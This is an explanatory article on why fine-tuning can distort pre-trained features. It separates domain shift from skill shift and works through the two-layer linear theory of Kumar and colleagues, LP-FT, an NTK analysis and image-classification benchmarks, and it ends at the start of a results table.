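# Feature distortion in fine-tuning, and the difference between domain shift and skill shift

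## Pre-trained features, fine-tuning, and two kinds of shift

A neural network is often pre-trained on a large, general dataset and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller dataset for one task. Fine-tuning makes the network better at data like the new dataset, but sometimes worse at data that differ from it. One proposed explanation, called feature distortion, is that fine-tuning changes the network's internal representations of some inputs and leaves others nearly unchanged, so its last layer no longer suits both. How much this matters seems to depend on whether the inputs changed between the datasets (domain shift) or the rule that links inputs to correct outputs changed (skill shift).

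### A classifier for satellite images

Suppose a classifier takes a colour satellite image x of a patch of ground and predicts a label y, one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as a hospital, a shopping mall or a road bridge. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks that test models on data that differ from their training data, includes this task, with images from five world regions and far fewer from Africa than from the Americas. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) point out in *OT on the Map* that researchers commonly train on data-rich regions and then apply the model to data-poor ones. In our example, engineers have labelled images of North America and need the classifier in Africa.

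The network's lower layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features. For each category, its last layer, the head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The network picks the category with the highest score. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) writes this for a single output as f(x) = vᵀg(x), where g(x) is the list of features and v is the list of weights in the head. Pre-training supplies g, often without labels. For example, the network can learn to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. The head has to be new because pre-training did not use the 62 categories.

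Linear probing freezes g and fits only v to the labelled North American images. Full fine-tuning starts from the same g, usually with a random v, and updates every parameter in both by gradient descent. It can fit the task more closely, but *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that it may overfit when the labelled dataset is small. LoRA and LP-FT are options in between. LoRA keeps the original weight matrices frozen and learns a small low-rank correction to them. LP-FT does linear probing first and then full fine-tuning, so that fine-tuning does not start with a random v.

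In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on new images from the distribution that supplied the fine-tuning data, here North America. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share on images from elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues made this comparison with Africa and Europe together as the OOD set, using a network pre-trained on unlabelled images from the same worldwide collection. On North America, full fine-tuning reached 56.5% accuracy and linear probing 49.1%. Outside North America the order reversed, with 32.0% for full fine-tuning and 36.6% for linear probing. (Guessing among the 62 categories would get under 2%.) The fine-tuned OOD figure comes from three runs and has a 90% interval of about 3.5 points either way, so the reversal looks real but not large. Both methods were much less accurate outside North America, and the choice between them affects only part of that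 drop.

### Inputs and rules

The probability of meeting a particular image together with a particular label splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how common each kind of input is. P(y|x) gives the correct output, or the probability of each output, for a given input. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how language researchers test models on unfamiliar data, describes P(y|x) as the factor that defines the task. Two datasets can differ in either or both.

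Domain shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Zhang and colleagues observe that houses in satellite images of the United States and Egypt look different because of architecture, urban planning and environment. A rooftop pattern that is rare in the American images may be common in the Egyptian ones, but the right label is "house" in both. Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure such shifts without using labels. For pairs of countries, they trained one model on each, recorded how much worse the foreign model did on the home country's test images, and compared that drop in performance with a distance between the two countries' data. On 25 countries from the 62-category task, the drop had a rank correlation of about 0.65 in absolute value with a distance computed from a pre-trained description of each location. This fits the idea that changed inputs cause much of the drop,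 but it doesn't rule out that countries with unusual images also have unusual labelling habits.

Skill shift is a change in P(y|x), which can occur even when the images stay the same. *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (Pant, 2026) compares two labels for the same satellite pixels from six countries. One label records whether the pixel lies inside a mapped field boundary, and the other whether a global land-cover map counts it as cropland. In the five countries with coverage figures, cropland covered 22–70% of the pixels and mapped fields only 0.1–18%. A simple classifier that looks at one pixel's colour bands at a time had an AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random positive above a random negative, where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.55–0.82 on the field labels and 0.79–0.96 on the cropland labels. Cropland has a recognisable colour, but whether a pixel is inside a field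 depends on what surrounds it. Changing only the labelling rule can therefore call for different features.

Both factors change at once if the engineers retrain their North American land-use classifier to mark fields in Kenya. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a spam filter trained on old email. The content and structure of messages have changed since then, and so has people's idea of what counts as spam.

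Domain shift and skill shift should be kept apart because old training examples remain correct under domain shift but become partly wrong under skill shift. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) works this out for linear regression. Suppose the true rule is y = β·x plus noise in training and y = β′·x plus noise at test time, with inputs that vary equally in all directions. With unlimited data the model learns β, and its test error, apart from noise, is ‖β − β′‖². With no data it predicts zero, and its error is ‖β′‖². Training on unlimited data therefore helps only if β·β′ > ½‖β‖². If β and β′ have equal length, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees, and beyond that the model does worse with unlimited training data than with none. When the rule has not changed, β = β′ and unlimited data bring the error to zero on any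 new inputs, provided the training inputs varied in every direction. Narrow fine-tuning sets don't meet that condition, and the feature distortion theorem addresses this case.

### Competing names

"Skill shift" has no settled meaning in the literature. In *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a test for programs that operate websites, nearly the same term means almost the opposite of what it means here, because the website changes while the task stays the same and the program has already learned the skill. The "skill" category in the *Generalization Analogies* benchmark (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the meaning here, since it groups tasks that need different kinds of processing.

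The closest established term is concept shift. Nguyen and colleagues use it for a change in the relation between input and label, and note that others use it for any change of distribution. Concept drift usually means the same thing with an emphasis on time. Raschka, for example, reserves it for a relation that changes as data accumulate. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) uses "posterior shift" for the strict case in which P(y|x) differs and P(x) does not.

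"Conditional shift" is a misleading name for skill shift, though it sounds like the best match, because it can also describe a domain shift. *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018) uses the term for a change in P(x|y), the look of each category, which changes both P(x) and P(y|x). *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) adds the condition that P(y) stays fixed. For example, P(x|y) changes when Egyptian houses look different from American ones. If every image still has one correct label, that label need not change, and the case is a domain shift. "Label shift" is also ambiguous. Raschka uses it for a change in how common the categories are, while the 2022 review of language research uses it for a change in P(y|x).

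"Domain shift" has wider and narrower senses. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang, 2026) defines it as any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and test, and divides it into covariate shift (only the distribution of inputs changes) and concept drift. Raschka uses it for cases where covariate shift and concept drift occur together. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) uses it for a difference in the distribution of inputs.

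From here on, domain shift has its narrow sense, in which P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Skill shift means that P(y|x) changes or is new, whether or not the inputs change. The term "concept shift" would not cover the second case because it presupposes an old rule, and a network pre-trained on unlabelled images has no earlier rule for the 62 categories.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning, deployment

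So far a shift has been a difference between two datasets, but fine-tuning involves three distributions: the pre-training data, the fine-tuning data, and the deployment data. In the running example these are unlabelled images from around the world, labelled images of North America, and images of Africa. The step from pre-training to fine-tuning brings a new rule, so it is a skill shift, and it also narrows the inputs to one continent. This is the task the network has to learn. The step from fine-tuning to deployment keeps the rule and changes the inputs. It tests robustness, because the network gets no labelled examples from the deployment data.

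People often confuse the shift from pre-training to fine-tuning data with the shift from fine-tuning to test data, since "domain shift" can describe either. When a network pre-trained on holiday photographs is fine-tuned on satellite images, the fine-tuning data show it the new domain, and large changes to its features may be what it needs. A network fine-tuned on images of North America and then used in Africa doesn't see the new domain during fine-tuning. Advice to preserve the pre-trained features makes sense only in the second situation, and only if those features were good for Africa to begin with. Kumar and colleagues assume good pre-trained features, and one way to get them is to pre-train on data that cover both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Africa is then outside the fine-tuning distribution but well inside the pre-training distribution.

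To isolate the step from pre-training to fine-tuning, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain Where?*, pre-trained the same network on 700,000 satellite images, either from a single continent or from all six in equal parts. They then gave it tasks with images from the whole world or from one continent. On a worldwide version of the land-use task, linear probing reached 33% after pre-training on Europe, 23% after the equal mixture, 15% after Africa and 12% with no pre-training. Full fine-tuning reached 66%, 54%, 30% and 22% in the same order. Pre-training on Europe gave the best results even on tasks from a single continent, so matching the pre-training continent to the task's continent was not the best choice. Only the variety of spectral values within each image correlated strongly with success. These results measure how useful the features were for learning a task, not how robust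 the resulting models were, and a method that does well on one may do badly on the other.

Pant added the same small decoder to two pre-trained satellite models and either froze the pre-trained part or fully fine-tuned it. The decoder has several layers, so the frozen version is not strictly linear probing. When training and test images came from the same country, the frozen and fine-tuned versions scored within 0.02 AUROC of each other in 9 of 12 combinations of model and country. Full fine-tuning did clearly better in Kenya, where only about one pixel in a thousand lies inside a mapped field. When the models were trained in one country and tested in another, the frozen versions of both did better than the fine-tuned ones, but only in an exploratory analysis that left Kenya out. Across all 30 transfers, a plain network trained from scratch beat both the frozen and the fine-tuned versions.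 These results are only suggestive evidence that freezing helps more with the robustness test than with the task itself.

*MMEarth-Bench* (2026) found a smaller performance gap between familiar and unseen regions for linear probing than for fine-tuning, and attributes this to the linear probe's lower capacity to fit the training regions. Since a smaller gap can come from lower accuracy on familiar regions, OOD accuracy itself is the right basis for comparison.

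### What counts as the input

The line between domain shift and skill shift depends on what we include in x. Suppose a language model receives an insulting sentence s together with an instruction u. If u asks whether the sentiment is positive, the answer is almost certainly no. If u asks whether the sentence is toxic, the answer is almost certainly yes. If x is the sentence alone, changing the instruction changes the rule, so this is a skill shift. If x is the instruction and the sentence together, one rule covers both cases and only the input is new, so this is a domain shift.

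The arithmetic shows how both can be right. Averaging over instructions,

P(yes|s) = P(u₁|s) · P(yes|s, u₁) + P(u₂|s) · P(yes|s, u₂)

where u₁ is the sentiment question and u₂ the toxicity question. Say P(yes|s, u₁) is 0.05 and P(yes|s, u₂) is 0.9. If the fine-tuning data contain only sentiment questions, P(yes|s) is 0.05. If half the questions in deployment are about toxicity, it is 0.475. The rule for s has changed although the rule for s and u together has not. The 2022 review of language research describes practitioners doing this on purpose: they add a marker for the task or the domain to the input, and a change of rule becomes a change of input. Its own example is the phrase "it doesn't run", a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.

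*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) proves a general version of this, which is not limited to instructions. If the distribution of an unobserved common cause changes, P(y|x) for the observed inputs can change even though the probability of y given all its direct causes is fixed. The textbook section *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, which have different names in different regions of the United States, so the right word for a given drink depends on location. If x includes the location, the rule for predicting the word from x stays the same across regions.

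Even with a larger input, we cannot always say whether P(y|x) has changed. If the toxicity question never occurs in the fine-tuning data, it has probability zero there, and a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes the general point that whether P(y|x) has changed is not well defined when new inputs lie outside everything seen in training. The claim that North America and Africa share one rule for "hospital" is therefore based on what people mean by the word, and the fine-tuning images cannot confirm it.

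A workable convention is to let x be the material the task operates on, such as an image or a passage of text, and to treat the instruction as the name of the task. If a model is fine-tuned to classify sentiment in product reviews, asking it to classify toxicity instead is a skill shift, and asking it to classify sentiment in film reviews is a domain shift. These labels are relative to the fine-tuning data. A language model that saw thousands of arguments about rudeness in pre-training may already have features that separate toxic sentences from harmless ones, even though its head was not trained to classify toxicity.

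## Why fine-tuning can distort features: a two-layer linear model

There is no known formula for the weights a deep network ends up with after fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues therefore analysed the smallest model that still has separate features and a head. Its features are linear, g(x) = Bx, where x is a list of d numbers and B is a matrix with k rows and d columns. The head is a list of k numbers, v, and the prediction is vᵀBx. They have in mind a d of around 10,000 and a k of around 100.

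Multiplying the two layers gives a single list of d weights, w = Bᵀv, so one layer could compute any function this model can. The second layer still matters because gradient descent updates v and B separately, and many different pairs fit the same training data. Fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same training loss and differ only in their starting weights, so a theory of fine-tuning has to track how the weights change from their pre-trained values.

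### What the model assumes

The correct output for every input x is y = v\*ᵀB\*x, with no noise. B\* is an ideal feature matrix, v\* is the ideal head for it, and w\* = B\*ᵀv\* is the vector of true weights. Pre-training supplies a matrix B₀ that is close to B\*. Each matrix has perpendicular rows of length one. The distance between the matrices is the largest factor by which B₀ − UB\* can stretch an input, minimized over all rotations U. Rotations don't matter because a head can undo them. ε is an upper bound on this distance, so ε = 0 means perfect features.

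The training inputs span an m-dimensional subspace S, where m is smaller than d − k. In the satellite example, a pattern of pixel values that occurs in African images but never in North American ones would be a direction outside S. Out-of-distribution inputs vary in every direction. Training uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Two of these assumptions restrict the model to domain shift. The first is that the rule v\*ᵀB\*x holds both in and out of distribution. In Kumar and colleagues' slides the two distributions differ only in x, so the step from fine-tuning to deployment is a pure domain shift. The second is that B₀ is close to B\*, which restricts the earlier step from pre-training to fine-tuning. The head is new, so the task is new to the network, but pre-training has already supplied the features the task needs.

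### Which features change

Take one training example (x, y) and let e = vᵀBx − y be the error on it. The loss is e². Since vᵀBx is the sum of vᵢBᵢⱼxⱼ over all i and j, the derivative of e² with respect to the entry Bᵢⱼ is 2e·vᵢ·xⱼ. Summing over n training examples gives the gradient for the whole matrix:

∇B = 2v(e₁x₁ᵀ + … + eₙxₙᵀ)

Every row of the gradient ∇B is a weighted sum of training inputs. If an input u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, each product xᵢᵀu is zero, so ∇B·u = 0, and Bu keeps its pre-trained value B₀u however long training lasts.

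Any input can be written as x = s + u, where s is in S and u is perpendicular to S. In this model, feature distortion means that fine-tuning changes the features of s but not those of u, and fits the head only to the changed features. If training scaled up all the features by the same factor, the head could shrink to compensate and the predictions would stay the same.

### A worked example

Kumar and colleagues illustrate distortion with a drawing of the case d = 2 and k = 1, where B is a single row b = (b₁, b₂) and the head is a single number v. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the size of the effect. The pre-trained feature b and the true weights are both (0.6, 0.8), so the features are perfect. There is one training input, (1, 0), with label 0.6. The head starts at 0.

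Linear probing needs v × 0.6 = 0.6, so v = 1. On the unseen input (0, 1) it predicts 1 × 0.8 = 0.80, which is correct.

Fine-tuning changes v and b₁, while b₂ stays at 0.8 because (0, 1) is perpendicular to the training input. With e = vb₁ − 0.6, gradient flow gives

dv/dt = −2e·b₁ and db₁/dt = −2e·v

Multiplying the first equation by 2v and the second by 2b₁ makes their right-hand sides equal. So v² and b₁² change at the same rate, and v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of 0 − 0.36 = −0.36. Training stops when vb₁ = 0.6, which together with the previous equation gives b₁ ≈ 0.898 and v ≈ 0.668. The model now gives the right output on the training input, but on (0, 1) it predicts 0.668 × 0.8 ≈ 0.53 instead of 0.80. This prediction is too small because b₁ grew during training, so the head fit the training input at only two-thirds of its ideal size, while b₂ did not grow.

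Stopping early would not have helped. The prediction on (0, 1) is always 0.8v, and v rises steadily from 0 to 0.668 without ever getting near 1. The starting value of the head does make a difference:

| Head at start | Final b₁ | Final v | Prediction on (1, 0) | Prediction on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.60 | −1.00 | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
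| 1 (the probe's solution) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |

All five runs fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them gets the second direction right.

### The same example with a new rule

If the pre-trained feature stays at (0.6, 0.8) but the true weights change to (0.8, −0.6), the result is a skill shift. The new weights are perpendicular to the old feature, so the feature carries no information about the new output. The assumption that B₀ is close to B\* fails because B₀ is now as far from B\* as possible.

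The training input (1, 0) now has the label 0.8. Linear probing needs v = 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 to fit it, and then predicts 1.07 on (0, 1). Fine-tuning from a zero head ends at b₁ = 1 and v = 0.8, and predicts 0.64 on (0, 1). The true label there is −0.6, so fine-tuning is less wrong, but only because its head is smaller. Neither method has any evidence about the second direction, because the only training input lies along the first.

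More varied training data can favor fine-tuning over the probe. Suppose the data also include the input (0, 1) with label −0.6. The probe needs a single number v that makes 0.6v close to 0.8 and 0.8v close to −0.6. The best choice is v = 0, which predicts 0 for every input. Fine-tuning can fit both labels, provided the head does not start at exactly 0, where all the gradients vanish. From a very small positive head, it ends near v = 0.79 and b = (1.02, −0.76). This replaces the pre-trained feature, and no head on the new feature could recover the old rule. Learning this task requires changing the feature that much.

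### The lower bound on fine-tuning's error

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues generalises the first version of the example, in which fine-tuning started from good features and still went wrong outside the training data. At every time t during fine-tuning,

√L_ood(t) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

The theorem requires cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) to be above zero. The quantities are:

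- L_ood(t) is the mean squared error on out-of-distribution inputs.
- Σ is the average of xxᵀ over out-of-distribution inputs, and σ_min(Σ) is its smallest singular value. It measures how much these inputs vary in the direction in which they vary least.
- R₀ is the space that the rows of B₀ span, which contains the input directions that the pre-trained features respond to. S⊥ contains the directions perpendicular to the training data. To find cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥), take every vector of length one in R₀, measure how much of its length lies in S⊥, and keep the smallest result. In the example it is 0.8.
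- φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²| measures how badly the starting head v₀ is aligned with the ideal head. For a zero head it is ‖v\*‖⁴. A random head drawn from a normal distribution is also badly aligned with high probability, whatever its variance.
- ε is the error of the pre-trained features, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the list of true weights.

The proof uses the conserved quantity from the example. In the general model, vvᵀ − BBᵀ does not change during training, a property known as balancedness. Suppose that at some point in training the fine-tuned model predicted almost correctly in every direction. Outside S the features still have their pre-trained values, which are nearly ideal, so correct predictions there require a head close to v\*. A head that starts out badly aligned has to change a lot to get there, and balancedness then forces the features to change by a matching amount. With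 the head near v\*, the changed features give wrong predictions inside S, which contradicts the assumption. In the example, a head of 1 would require b₁² = 1.36, and the prediction on (1, 0) would be 1.17 instead of 0.6. The fine-tuned model must therefore be wrong in some direction, and this causes out-of-distribution error because the out-of-distribution inputs cover all directions.

The theorem requires m < d − k, but with two input dimensions both sides equal 1. Adding a third input dimension that neither the feature nor the rule uses would satisfy this condition without changing any of the numbers above. If the out-of-distribution inputs vary equally in all directions, the formula then gives a minimum error of 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.20, compared with the actual error of 0.27. These are close partly by luck, because the bound holds only up to a constant factor.

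In high dimensions the guarantee is much weaker. For 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and a randomly placed training subspace of 5,000 dimensions, Kumar and colleagues' approximation for random subspaces gives a cosine of about 0.6. With perfect features, a zero head and ‖w\*‖ = 1, the bound is then about 0.015, on a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect result for fine-tuning, but the harm it guarantees could be tiny. If ε exceeds 0.015, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing.

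Kumar and colleagues note that the bound shows errors in only some directions outside the training data. They conjecture that the smallest angle between the subspaces could replace the largest, which would extend the result to every direction. They also suspect that the minus sign before ε is an artefact. It is there because errors in the pre-trained features and errors from fine-tuning could in principle cancel, though they think this is unlikely.

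### Comparing fine-tuning with the probe

Comparing the two methods requires an upper bound on the error of linear probing as well as the lower bound for fine-tuning. For this comparison, Kumar and colleagues assume that the in-distribution inputs fill a subspace S with more dimensions than there are features (k < m < d − k) and that there are at least m training examples. The probe's out-of-distribution error is then at most proportional to ε / cos² θ_max(R₀, S). The angle is now measured to the training subspace itself, because the training inputs provide little signal for fitting the probe's weight on a feature they hardly activate.

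Theorem 3.5 combines the two bounds. As B₀ approaches B\*, the ratio

L_ood(linear probing) / L_ood(fine-tuning)

converges in probability to zero. The fine-tuning error in the denominator is the lowest at any point in training, so the result covers early stopping with perfect knowledge of when to stop. The feature directions must be neither entirely inside nor entirely outside the training subspace in the sense of the two cosines, and for a random subspace this holds with probability one. The theorem describes a limit. For normally distributed inputs, Kumar and colleagues also give a threshold for ε below which the probe wins with high probability. The threshold shrinks as the number of features grows, and it contains an unspecified constant, so no one can check whether a real network meets it.

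In distribution, by contrast, fine-tuning does better than linear probing when the features are imperfect. Proposition 3.6 assumes that w\* lies outside R₀, so that no head on the pre-trained features can express the true rule, and that fine-tuning reaches a local minimum. In a two-layer linear network, every local minimum of the squared loss is also a global one, so fine-tuning fits all the training examples exactly. These examples span S and their labels have no noise, so the in-distribution error is zero. Linear probing has only k weights to fit m > k directions, so it almost surely cannot fit them all.

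When the features are slightly wrong, fine-tuning can fit the training data better than a linear probe. Suppose the feature is (0.6, 0.8), the true weights are (0.8, 0.6), and the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With its best head, 0.96, the probe predicts 0.58 and 0.77, while the labels are 0.8 and 0.6. Fine-tuning gets both right. This advantage depends on clean labels as well as imperfect features, because fitting noisy labels exactly would mean fitting the noise too.

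The proofs therefore show a trade-off under domain shift, but only for linear regression, not for classification or models with nonlinear layers. In a deep network, almost every weight affects the features of almost every input, so fine-tuning also changes the features of unseen inputs, and the result that Bu stays at B₀u no longer holds exactly. The theory predicts at most that these features change less than those of the training inputs.

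### Why probe first

LP-FT starts fine-tuning from the probe's solution, so the table of starting heads shows what it could gain. Other researchers had already used the procedure as a practical trick, and Kumar and colleagues proposed it to keep the out-of-distribution accuracy of the probe and the in-distribution accuracy of fine-tuning. On average over their real datasets, LP-FT did better than both methods.

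The theoretical support for linear probing before fine-tuning is thin, because Proposition 3.7 covers only perfect features. With such features, linear probing recovers the ideal head exactly, so every training error is zero, and so are the gradients for v and B. Fine-tuning then changes nothing, and the out-of-distribution error stays at zero. If fine-tuning starts from a random head instead, the error is above zero throughout training. But linear probing alone already solves the task when the features are perfect, and Kumar and colleagues call the proposition a first cut.

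LP-FT would be useful when the features are imperfect, but the proof is missing for that case. A well-aligned head makes φ small, which removes the lower bound on the error but does not set an upper bound. In the first row of the table, the head starts at −1 and φ is zero, because φ² depends only on the square of v₀ᵀv\*. Theorem 3.3 therefore gives no bound, yet fine-tuning ends with −0.80 on (0, 1), the worst result in the table. Proving an upper bound would require following the whole path of v and B, for which Kumar and colleagues knew no closed form outside special cases. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) has since derived exact training dynamics for a class of two-layer linear networks. It also includes experiments on how changing the balance between the layers after pre-training affects fine-tuning on a new dataset.

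### A linear approximation for real networks

In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) analyze LP-FT differently, using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and their analysis applies to classifiers with any feature extractor. The NTK describes training when the network's output is approximated by its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting parameters. Under this approximation, the kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) describes how a training step on example xᵢ changes the output for x.

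Let the classifier be Vg(x) + c, where V has one row of weights per class and c is a constant per class. The subscript 0 marks values at the start of fine-tuning. The kernel splits into two parts:

Θ(x, xᵢ) = P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)

P is the effect of changing the head. It equals g₀(x)·g₀(xᵢ) + 1 for each class, and so depends only on the pre-trained features. F is the effect of changing the features, and V₀ enters it twice, once on each side. For the features themselves, one step over the training set with learning rate η gives

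g(x) − g₀(x) = η Σᵢ Θg(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀδᵢ

where Θg is the kernel of the feature extractor and δᵢ is the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. If the extractor is linear, Θg(x, xᵢ) is x·xᵢ times the identity matrix. It vanishes when x is perpendicular to the training inputs, and the unchanged features of the two-layer model reappear as a special case.

According to the formula, features change less after probing for two reasons. The first is that the probe has already reduced the errors δᵢ, which is close to Kumar and colleagues' reason. The second is the size of the head. Doubling V₀ doubles the change in the features but quadruples the change in the output that comes through F, so with a large head, small feature changes are enough to correct the output.

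Linear probing produces large heads. Once most examples are classified correctly, cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the head grows. Full fine-tuning can also reduce the loss by moving the features, but a probe can change only the head. Tomihari and Sato tested this on text classification with RoBERTa, a language model. Probing raised the norm of the head from 0.95 to 24.8 on one small dataset and from 0.78 to 31.0 on another, while full fine-tuning barely changed it. They also rescaled the head by hand before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, and LP-FT changed features less than ordinary fine-tuning did. This supports the idea that head size itself affects how much the features change.

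The regression example seems to contradict this, since a starting head of 2 gave a prediction of 1.55. But in regression the size of the output matters, so an oversized head creates errors that training must then correct. In classification, multiplying the head by a positive number leaves the top-scoring class unchanged, but it changes the predicted probabilities, and a large head can make them overconfident. In Tomihari and Sato's calibration test on one of the datasets, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 21.7 points for LP-FT and 21.2 for full fine-tuning, so the larger head did little harm on average. The worst gap was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data reduced both average gaps to about 5 points.

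The kernel also partly answers the question Proposition 3.7 left open. After probing, the head is near its optimum, so most of the output change comes through F. On one dataset, F's share of the change was practically 100% for LP-FT and 20% for full fine-tuning. With a linear extractor, F is zero for inputs perpendicular to the training data. LP-FT would then correct the outputs inside the training subspace and keep the probe's outputs outside it, even with imperfect features. However, this argument is about small changes and doesn't prove what happens over the whole course of training. Tomihari and Sato acknowledge that their analysis covers a single epoch in the linear regime. The approximation also works best when the features barely move, so it is less reliable for full fine-tuning than for LP-FT.

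Tomihari and Sato show that, in the linear model, LoRA has the same P as full fine-tuning and, with high probability, an F close to a scaled copy of the one in full fine-tuning. LoRA would then distort features in the same pattern but with a different strength. The probability they state is above zero only for ranks of 38 or more, so the evidence for smaller ranks is experimental. On the dataset they examined, the singular values of F for LoRA and full fine-tuning were closely aligned after rescaling.

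### When pre-training lacks a feature

The case for LP-FT weakens when the new task needs a feature that pre-training did not learn. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a nonlinear model of this situation. The correct output is a sum of ReLU units, each of which outputs max(0, w·x), and pre-training has found all the units except one. The input distribution stays the same, so the change from the old task to the new one is a pure skill shift.

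Even with unlimited data, linear probing learns the wrong weights for the old units, because it adjusts them to make up for part of the missing unit's output. Once fine-tuning begins to learn the new unit, these weights have to move back, and the old features change too. In an experiment with 20 known units, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, LP-FT did well in the first epochs and then got worse on test data. By the end, its distortion was comparable to that of full fine-tuning. Boursier and Flammarion measure distortion by how poorly the fine-tuned features perform on the old task after refitting the head. The test inputs came from the training distribution, so the experiment shows that distortion can also hurt in-distribution accuracy.

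Their alternative is to train the head much faster than the features throughout fine-tuning. In the limit of an infinitely fast head, a unit's direction changes at a rate proportional to 1/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is its initial size. An unused unit left over from pre-training is small, so it turns quickly towards the missing feature while the old units stay almost still. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the number of examples needed to find the new feature is at most proportional to d and doesn't depend on the number of old features. Learning all the features from scratch needs a number at least proportional to d times the number of features. The proof assumes perpendicular features, exact recovery of the old ones, and an input dimension that grows with the square of the number of features.

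In the experiment, this method and a penalty on moving the feature weights away from their pre-trained values both caused almost no distortion. On a real image dataset, Kumar and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with LP-FT ahead of both a higher learning rate for the head and explicit regularisation. That dataset's classes come from the image collection used in pre-training, so the task may have needed no new feature, but neither experiment tests this explanation.

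The initial weights before pre-training also affect how readily a network reuses old features, but the two-layer linear model leaves them out by starting from a fixed B₀. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network in which each input number has its own feature weight and head weight. Among all the rules that fit the new data, fine-tuning reaches the one with the lowest total penalty, and the penalty is lower for input numbers that mattered in pre-training. Larger initial weights in the new head even out the penalties until pre-training no longer influences the result. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layer let the network reuse old features and still select among them, which helps when the new task needs only some of them. Anguita and colleagues found that these initial scales also affected generalisation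 in image classifiers and in Transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

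## Ten image-classification shifts: fine-tuning against linear probing

The linear model predicts that, with good pre-trained features and a large domain shift, fine-tuning does better than linear probing in distribution but worse out of distribution (OOD). Kumar and colleagues tested this on deep image classifiers trained on six datasets. Two of the datasets have more than one OOD test set, so there are ten shifts in all.

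### The ten shifts

All ten are domain shifts, because the categories keep their meaning while the images change. Living-17 has 17 animal categories and takes its images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs whose 1,000 classes fit into a hierarchy. Raghunathan, in *Rethinking fine-tuning to mitigate feature distortion*, explains that the training and test images for each category come from different classes below it in the hierarchy. For example, the training bears are black bears and sloth bears, and the test bears are brown bears and polar bears. The correct label for a polar bear is "bear" whether or not the training data contain one. Entity-30 applies the same idea to 30 broader categories, such as fruit and insect.

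DomainNet shows the same 40 kinds of object in several styles. Kumar and colleagues trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. A classifier trained on sketches learns little about colour or texture. The satellite set, the running example, has training images from North America and test images from Africa and Europe.

The other two training sets are CIFAR-10, which has ten categories such as dog and airplane, and ImageNet itself. The test sets for CIFAR-10 are STL, a separate collection that shares nine of the categories, and CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers collected later using nearly the same procedure. ImageNet has four test sets: ImageNetV2 (a similar re-collection), ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-A (photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong).

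### Pre-trained models and tuning

The theory assumes features that already suit both the ID and the OOD images, and Kumar and colleagues chose pre-trained models with this in mind. For CIFAR-10, Living-17 and Entity-30 they used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, which needs no labels. Its training images included polar bears, though never labelled as such. For the satellite task they used MoCo-TP, a related method, pre-trained on unlabelled satellite images. For DomainNet and ImageNet they used two versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text and whose training data included both photographs and sketches. They expected that fine-tuning might win with a less suitable model, such as one pre-trained on ImageNet for the satellite task. The results therefore cover cases likely to meet the theory's conditions, and they don't show how often those conditions hold in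 practice.

For fine-tuning and LP-FT, Kumar and colleagues tried six learning rates with three runs each, and kept the learning rate and stopping point that did best on held-out ID images. They chose the strength of the probe's penalty on large weights the same way. Because ImageNet is much larger, they tried only three learning rates on it, with one run each. They did not use OOD images for any of these choices.

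### Results

On average, fine-tuning reached 85.1% ID and 59.3% OOD, linear probing 82.9% and 66.2%, and LP-FT 85.7% and 68.9%. The OOD accuracies were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
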